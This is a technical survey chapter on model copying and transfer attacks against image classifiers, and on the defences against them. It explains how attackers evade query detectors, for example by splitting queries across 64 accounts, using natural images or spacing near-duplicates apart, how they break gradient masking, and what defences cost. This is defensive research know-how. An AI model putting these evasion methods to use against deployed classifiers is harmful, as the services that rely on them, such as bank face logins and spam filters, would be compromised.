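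Angell and colleagues made jailbreaks transfer better by training substitute models on the target's harmless answers. A defence that keeps a student model from learning mathematics might not prevent this kind of imitation.

### Recognising a copying attempt

An operator who can detect copying would not have to degrade anyone's answers. PRADA looks for copying by analysing the distribution of each client's successive queries. It assumes that the distances between ordinary queries roughly follow a bell curve, and it raises an alarm when a client's queries depart from that pattern.

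This test can detect the attack of Papernot and colleagues because the attack makes each new digit by shifting the pixels of an old one by 0.1. Each image has 784 pixels, so the new one lies at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, while two unrelated digits usually lie much further apart and at more varied distances. After a few rounds, the client's history contains thousands of unusually close pairs. *PRADA* reports that the method detected all previous copying attacks with no false alarms.

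That result applies to attacks designed before the detector existed. An attacker who knows about the detector can divide the queries between accounts. Six rounds starting from 100 digits produce 64 related images for each original, or 6,400 in total. If the attacker splits these across 64 accounts, each account can submit 100 images that all come from different originals. The operator would then have to compare queries across accounts to find the close pairs.

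An attacker can evade detection even more simply by using natural images. Jagielski and colleagues point out that attacks that choose all their queries in advance bypass detectors of this kind. *HODA* (2021) makes the same criticism of SEAT, a detector that looks for groups of similar queries, because unrelated photographs form no such groups. It also cites evidence that several methods for spotting unusual inputs perform poorly against copying with natural photographs.

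In Orekondy and colleagues' tests without a defence, copies made with natural images were more accurate on all six targets than copies made with artificially altered ones. On the bird classifier, natural images gave 65.1% accuracy, while Papernot and colleagues' method, which uses altered images, gave 6.8%. A detector that catches only altered images would therefore miss the attacks that produce the more accurate copies.

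For transfer, though, the detector might be more useful than this comparison suggests. In Moshruba and Parsa's experiments, the best queries were altered images much like those in the final attack. If attackers had to query with natural images instead, their copy could be accurate on photographs but wrong on inputs that lie between them. The experiments on natural images measured only the copy's accuracy, so they don't show how well attacks built on it would transfer.

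There may also be a limit to what any detector can catch. Karchmer (2023) studied defences that watch only the queries, which he calls observational. He proved that, for models that a small decision tree can represent, no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest users through and stop every efficient copying attack. The proof assumes that a well-known cryptographic problem is hard to solve. The attacker builds queries that no efficient test can tell from ordinary ones, and holds secret information that makes the answers useful for copying.

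The theorem means that watching queries alone can't give an operator a general guarantee. It doesn't show that every detector fails in practice, because it concerns simple models and particular kinds of ordinary traffic, and the attacks on image classifiers described here don't use its construction.

### Watching for near-duplicates during an attack

A related group of defences tries to detect attackers who search for an adversarial example directly on the target by submitting many slightly different versions of one input. In 2020, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection, which records past queries and raises an alarm when new ones are too similar to them. Blacklight, published in 2022, compares compact fingerprints of all incoming queries, so an attacker can't hide the similarity by dividing the queries between accounts.

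Honest users can also trigger alarms that detect similar queries, for example by submitting several frames from one video or by cropping a photograph and trying again. The operator has to set the threshold loosely enough to allow this, which an attacker can exploit. Feng and others (2023) adapted existing attacks to find out how different two queries must be to avoid detection, and then to keep their queries at least that far apart. The adapted attacks beat several stateful defences that had stopped the original versions.

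Even a perfect detector of near-duplicate queries would do little once the attacker has a good copy of the model and can search for adversarial images on the copy. If the attacker has never sent the original image to the target, the record of past queries contains nothing similar to the adversarial image.

Stateful detection does obstruct the attacks between these two extremes, such as Shen and colleagues' method, which submits one variation after another on the same picture. If the operator blocks such attacks, an attacker has to succeed in one or a few attempts, and the quality of the substitute matters more. The defence may therefore encourage attackers to make a closer copy, which is a reason to combine it with measures that make copying harder.

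### Making queries expensive

An operator can charge more, limit how many queries each account may send, or require the user's computer to solve a puzzle before each answer. Dziedzic and others proposed using puzzles in 2022, with the puzzles getting harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model.

This table compares the 6,400-query attack with an honest customer who sends 50 queries a day. Its first row uses prices from Shen and colleagues' tests, in which image services charged up to $1.50 per thousand requests.

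| Cost of one query | Copying with 6,400 queries | Honest customer, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0015 | $9.60 | 8 cents |
| $0.015 | $96 | 75 cents |
| $0.15 | $960 | $7.50 |
| 1 second of computing | 1 hour 47 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 seconds of computing | 7.4 days | 1 hour 23 minutes |

The attacker pays 128 times as much as the customer in every row. Raising a flat price doesn't change that ratio, so a price high enough to deter copying may drive honest customers away first. The puzzles are meant to avoid this problem. If ordinary queries take 1 second and suspicious ones take 100 seconds, the attack takes a week, while the customer still waits less than a minute in total. But the operator has to recognise suspicious queries, and an attacker who sends natural photographs may get the easy puzzles too. The attacker can also spread the puzzles over a hundred processors, which cuts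 the week to under two hours.

A limit of 100 queries a day per account would stretch the attack to 64 days on one account, but an attacker with 64 accounts could finish it in a day. How well the limit works therefore depends on how strictly new accounts are checked. With strict checks, it can leave attackers like Yu and colleagues with a poor copy.

Attackers can also respond to higher prices by sending fewer queries. On the Amazon and Google digit classifiers, cutting the number of queries from 6,400 to 800 lowered the transfer rate of a neural-network substitute by only 9 to 13 percentage points. If the price rose eightfold, an attacker who made the same cut would therefore have the same bill and a somewhat less effective attack. Suitable unlabelled data reduces the number of queries needed even further. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an attacker who also learned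 from unlabelled photographs made a more accurate copy with 250 queries than ordinary training produced with 4,000.

Finally, the attacker can spread the price of a copy over many attacks. A spammer who spends $960 on a copy and uses it to send a thousand messages has paid 96 cents per message. At the lowest price in the table, the copy would add about one cent per message. The higher price would probably deter a spammer who earns pennies from each message, but it would hardly matter to someone trying to get past a bank's face-recognition login.

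An operator who fails to prevent copying may still be able to prove it with a watermark, an unusual response planted in the target's answers that a model trained on them will reproduce. *HODA* notes that watermarks establish who owns a copied model but don't prevent copying. They are of little use against transfer attacks, because the operator has to query the suspected copy to find the mark, and an attacker can keep the copy on a private computer.

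## Defences that must hold when the copy is good

An operator who can't stop copying has to plan for attackers who have a good copy. These attackers can run white-box attacks on the copy and expect most of the resulting adversarial examples to fool the target. Every adversarial example that Jagielski and colleagues made on their nearly exact copies fooled the target. In NIST's terminology, attackers with a good copy are still black-box attackers, because the term refers only to what they can see of the target, not to what they have worked out about it.

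Once an attacker has a good copy, keeping the model's parameters secret no longer protects it much. An operator can estimate how much a model depends on that secrecy by attacking it with examples crafted on unrelated substitute models, and then with full access to its parameters. The difference between the two results is roughly how much an attacker could gain from a better copy.

### Hiding the gradients

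Some defences rely on gradient masking, which hinders attacks that follow the model's gradient but doesn't move the decision boundary away from the data. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar training examples. Its label doesn't change gradually as the input moves, so it has no useful gradient. But if an attacker trains an ordinary neural network on its labels, the copy has useful gradients that point towards roughly the same boundary.

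Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation on digit classifiers. This defence trains a network so that its output barely responds to small changes near the training images. It stopped the fast gradient sign method when the researchers ran the attack on the distilled network itself. When they used the same method to make attack images on a substitute network, those images fooled the distilled network at every distillation setting they tried, because the substitute was not distilled.

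Adversarial training was also tested with two perturbation sizes, measured on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the attack worked.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Attack made on the target itself | Attack made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

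After training on inputs with small adversarial changes, the target resisted the white-box attack much better than the attack from the substitute. Someone with full access can do anything an outsider can, so the white-box attack must have done worse because the target's gradients were misleading. Training with larger changes stopped both attacks at an ε of 0.3. But all the attacks took a single step, so these results don't show how well the target would resist a stronger attack.

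Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on gradient masking. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, using three techniques:

- If a processing step has no gradient, the attacker runs the step normally but uses a smooth approximation of it when calculating the gradient.
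- If the model behaves randomly, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- If a long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables.

One of the broken defences replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0%. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had appeared to reach 80%, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. There was already a sign of this weakness in the developers' own tests, where adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

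These techniques also help an attacker who has extracted an exact copy. The copy has the same unhelpful gradients as the target, so a rougher copy might work better without these techniques.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking, including transfer attacks that beat white-box ones, single-step attacks that beat many-step ones, and attacks that fail even when the attacker may change the input without limit. A model can show none of the five and still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test.

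### Moving the boundary away from the data

Done properly, adversarial training moves the boundary itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J for its loss. The inner part finds the allowed change to each training input that gives the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make that loss as small as possible. If the highest loss is small, every other allowed change also gives a small loss, whichever substitute the attacker used to find it.

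In the earlier example with data points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), weights of (1, 0) and (1, 3) both classify the points correctly, but the boundary for (1, 3) passes only 0.316 from each point. If the developer trains against changes of length up to 0.5, the inner step finds changes that cross this boundary. Training then shrinks the second weight until it is below about 1.7, which puts the boundary more than 0.5 from each point. Even an attacker with an exact copy then needs a change longer than 0.5.

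For a neural network, nobody can calculate the worst change exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that increase the loss and brings the input back within the limit if a step goes outside it. They ran this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different places with nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjecture that other attacks using gradients won't find much higher losses. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the method works.

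"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best adversarially trained digit classifier kept more than 89% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 95% under transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 46% and 64%. A perfect copy allows a white-box attack, so it would have lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 18 percentage points more than the substitutes in the test did. Athalye and colleagues could not break adversarial training, but a white-box attacker still succeeds on about half of the CIFAR-10 images.

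Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested transfer much more broadly in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine attacks on 12 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and 66 defended ones, which other researchers had built to resist adversarial examples. The substitutes were ready-made models, some also defended. The table gives the targets' average error over the nine attacks at ε = 8/255.

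| Substitute | Error of ordinary targets | Error of defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% |
| Ordinary | 77.41% | 14.82% |
| Least robust defended model | 20.70% | 19.43% |
| Middling defended model | 26.83% | 21.28% |
| Most robust defended model | 28.21% | 20.55% |

Attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. The best attack from an undefended substitute raised the defended targets' error by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points, to 29.47%. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations used only undefended substitutes and so made defended models look safer than they are. Defended targets still classified about 70% of the images correctly under the best attack against them, while undefended targets classified less than 2% correctly under the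 best attack against them.

A defended substitute's robustness seemed to have little effect on how well its attacks transferred. Fenaux and colleagues chose ten defended models of increasing robustness and used each as a substitute to attack the others. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the substitute's robustness and the attack's success lay between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but with ten substitutes a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. None of the substitutes had been trained on a target's answers, so a good copy might do more damage than any of them.

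When nobody is attacking, the defended models in the table make about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training also requires a considerably larger model. The protection covers only the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a model that resists small changes to every pixel may have little resistance to changes measured in another way.

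### Training on attacks from other models

Finding the worst change to an image in many steps is slow, so developers of large image classifiers first tried adversarial training with single-step attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that a model trained this way can lower its training loss without becoming robust. It can instead learn gradient masking, in which its loss curves so sharply around each image that a single step goes in a useless direction.

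In tests on two ImageNet classifiers with the same design, a single-step white-box attack caused an error rate of 69.6% on the ordinary classifier, while the best attack transferred from another model caused 43.8%. On the adversarially trained classifier, the best transfer attack caused more errors than the white-box attack, 36.3% compared with 26.6%.

Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on other models that are already trained, so the model in training can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which it faced other teams' black-box attacks. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the method trains more slowly than standard adversarial training and gives slightly lower accuracy. It also reports that an attack can still get past the defence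 by taking a small random step before following the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error that a future black-box attacker can cause, provided the attacker is not "much stronger" on average than the attacks used in training. An attacker who has copied the defended model might well be much stronger than attacks made on unrelated models, in which case the bound does not apply.

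### PubDef and the problem of a private copy

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defends only against attackers who use public models. It assumes that these attackers can't train a model of their own or send the target many queries. This narrower aim is meant to let the model keep nearly all of its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

PubDef makes its training examples in advance on a few public models. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted these models by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the total length of the change, and training to withstand corrupted images. For CIFAR-10 they used one model of each kind. They then attacked the target using 24 public models and 11 methods, 264 combinations in all, and reported its accuracy under the combination that lowered it most.

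| Images | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
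| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The defence also worked against attacks built using public models and methods that were not used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 1.7 points lower against these attacks than against those used in training. Attacks built using four public models at once did no better than the best attack built using one.

PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.6% against attacks from the best public substitute, but a white-box attack reduced it to 0%. Nearly every image therefore has an adversarial example within the permitted distance, in a direction that attacks on the public models don't find. Accuracy would be close to zero against an attacker with an exact copy, so the protection could depend almost entirely on how closely the copy matches the defended model.

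Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could use the target to label images, train a private substitute on them and perhaps get past PubDef, but they did not test this. Another of their experiments suggests that attacks from an unfamiliar kind of substitute can greatly reduce accuracy. When they left the corruption-trained model out of PubDef's training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.6% to 56.9%, and the most damaging attack came from a model of that kind. PubDef is not trained against copies of itself either. But a poor copy, trained on ordinary photographs, might learn little that the public models have not already learned, and then its attacks would mostly fail.

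An operator could make copies of a PubDef model, add attacks from those copies to the training data and train again. Attackers could then copy the new model, so the operator would have to repeat the process. As the copies improved, this would become closer to adversarial training on the model itself, and would probably cause the same loss of accuracy.

### Ensembles of different models

A target that combines several models is harder to fool if those models have different weaknesses. DVERGE tries to achieve this by training each model on adversarial examples made against the others. TRS, whose bounds on transfer appeared earlier, tries to do so by penalising large gradients and similarity between the models' gradients.

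An attacker who copies an ensemble's combined answers can fool it with a smaller change than one who knows only a single member. Suppose the target averages the scores of four linear classifiers, an input lies at distance 1 from each one's boundary, and their gradients are equally long and all perpendicular. An attacker who knows only one member moves straight towards that member's boundary, which lowers the average score a quarter as fast as the member's own score, and so needs a change of 4. An attacker who has copied the combined answers finds the best direction, which lowers the average half as fast as each member's score falls along its own gradient, and so needs a change of 2. This is still twice the change needed to cross a single member's boundary, so the ensemble gives some protection even against a good copy.

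Real models trained on the same task can't differ this much. The two methods did poorly on their own when Sitawarin and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with the same 264 attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
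| One model with adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |

Adding adversarial training helped both methods, but neither combination resisted attack better than a single adversarially trained model. Sitawarin and colleagues also applied the TRS penalties between the target and public models to directly reduce their resemblance, which gave 49.9% accuracy under attack. The attackers used only public models, so these tests don't show how the ensembles would fare against a model trained to copy their combined answers.

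### Rejecting suspect inputs

A classifier can reject an input instead of assigning it to a class. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) added a NULL label for invalid inputs and trained networks to assign it to adversarial examples.

The training must not teach the network to reject harmless variations. Hosseini and colleagues measured how many pixels an attack needed to change before an ordinary network made a mistake. If changing up to a certain share of pixels caused the network to misclassify 30% of images, they trained the defended network to give an image with that many changes a 30% probability of being NULL. Images with small changes therefore keep their original label, while those with large changes are rejected.

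The defence hardly changed accuracy on ordinary inputs, which was 99.46% on MNIST digits and 97.37% on German traffic signs. No adversarial digits transferred to the defended network, whereas 66% of targeted attacks transferred to an undefended network without any queries when the attacker could change 10% of the pixels. Moderate changes to traffic signs still fooled the defended network in fewer than 10% of cases.

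Hosseini and colleagues also let the attacker query the defended network. The attacker could discard the inputs that the network labelled NULL or train the substitute to predict the NULL label too. Predicting it worked slightly better, but neither approach helped much. The network labelled most altered inputs NULL, so the attacker learned little about where the other boundaries lay. This is an advantage against copying, because the best copies in Moshruba and Parsa's experiments came from labels on heavily altered images.

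But these attackers had only 100 to 150 labelled images for training, and Hosseini and colleagues did not test an attack with full knowledge of the defended network's parameters. A closer copy would also include the boundary around the NULL region, so the attacker could search for an input that avoids both the correct label and NULL. Other detectors have failed in such tests. Athalye and colleagues found that one detector, which compares an input with its neighbours, missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even when the attacker had ignored the detector.

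### Randomness and replacement

Adding a little random noise to every input can make a model's answers less useful to an attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this existing defence on PubDef against an attack that searches directly on the target with 1,000 queries. The noise raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack from 8.8% to 75.6% and lowered its accuracy on unattacked inputs from 96.1% to 92.6%.

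An attacker with a good copy doesn't need to query the target and can simulate a defence's randomness on the copy. Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that resized each photograph to a random size and placed it at random on a larger background. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack and had called an attack on all the possible sizes and positions computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a random sample of sizes and positions, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

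An operator can also replace the model periodically so that existing copies go out of date. This helps only if the new boundary differs from the old one where the attacker's examples lie, and a model retrained on similar data may barely differ there. For example, replacing one of Papernot and colleagues' separately trained logistic regressions with another would leave more than 94% of an attacker's stored examples working. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' study of vision-language models, two more passes of training removed most of an image jailbreak's effect.

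Before replacing a model, an operator can run old adversarial examples on the proposed replacement to check whether they still work. If the operator replaces the model every week and an attacker can copy it in a day, the attacker has a current copy six days out of seven. Yu and colleagues copied commercial image services with only a few thousand queries, so the operator would have to replace the model often or make copying much slower.

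### What secrecy is worth

Fenaux and colleagues used their results to estimate the value of a small secret, namely whether the operator has defended the model at all. They treated the problem as a game. The operator chooses a defended or an ordinary target, the attacker chooses a defended or an ordinary substitute, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. These are the payoffs for one attack on ImageNet:

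| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended substitute and the error rate is 36.41%. If the operator keeps secret which model is in use, and uses an ordinary one 21.53% of the time, the expected error is 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker chooses, which is 0.34 percentage points lower. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of image set and attack, reducing the error by between 0.02 and 1.04 points.

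Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Transparency does weaken security in their game, but the effect is tiny compared with that of defending the model, which reduces the error from 58.16% to 36.41% against an attacker who knows which type of target they face.

The game also assumes that every input is an attack. The ordinary ImageNet models had an average error of 24.22% without an attack, and the defended ones 28.34%. On the table's figures, a defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only if at least about 16% of its inputs are attacks. If a mistake caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%. A photo-sorting service might reasonably go without the defence, but a malware detector probably shouldn't.

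Sitawarin and colleagues make the wider case for secrecy, arguing that designing for an attacker who knows everything gives up too much accuracy on ordinary inputs to stop an attack that few people can carry out. They would rather keep the parameters secret, limit and monitor queries, and train the model against the attacks that remain. This approach makes sense if copying is difficult and most attackers use public models instead.

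Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can query it. Attackers can get even the parameters if the model runs on users' devices. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Liang and others reverse-engineered Google's phishing-page filter.

A stolen model is also harder to replace than a stolen password, because the new model has to perform the same task and will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses. An operator can sensibly keep the parameters secret to make attacks harder, as long as the service would still be tolerably safe without that secrecy.

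### Safeguards outside the model

Before releasing a model, the operator can attack it with full access and with methods designed for its defence. Athalye and colleagues recommend trying many attacks and counting the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each fool the model on 30% of images, the combined rate could be as high as 60% if they succeed on different images. They also recommend testing again after every change to the defence. The operator can also build a copy from the model's answers, as an outsider would, and measure how many adversarial examples transfer from it. Of the defences described here, only NULL labelling and Papernot and colleagues' digit classifiers were tested this way.

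A second check on each decision helps if it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose an attack fools the main model 90% of the time. If a second model fails independently on 10% of inputs, the attack gets past both 9% of the time. But if the second model was trained on similar data and 60% of the successful examples transfer to it, the attack gets past both 54% of the time. A check that uses different information is safer. For example, an email service can check the sender's history as well as the words of the message, and a building's entry system can require a card as well as a face scan.

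People can also review some decisions. Small changes to an image rarely mislead a person, so a reviewer will usually label it correctly. Many systems send reviewers only the cases the classifier is unsure about, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that this misses adversarial examples, which can produce a wrong label with high confidence. It is better to choose cases by how much harm a mistake would do. In medicine, for example, Hosseini and colleagues suggest ordering further tests when an input looks suspect, since an unnecessary test does less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

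The operator can also limit the damage from any single wrong answer. A bank can delay a large transfer that follows a face login, and an email service can open attachments in an isolated environment even if its filter has passed them. Locking an account after a failed attempt works well against an attacker with a poor substitute model. If 30% of their examples transfer, three attempts would succeed about 66% of the time, but a lockout after the first failure keeps the figure at 30%. If 95% transfer, the attacker will probably get in on the first attempt, so the damage depends on what that login allows them to do.
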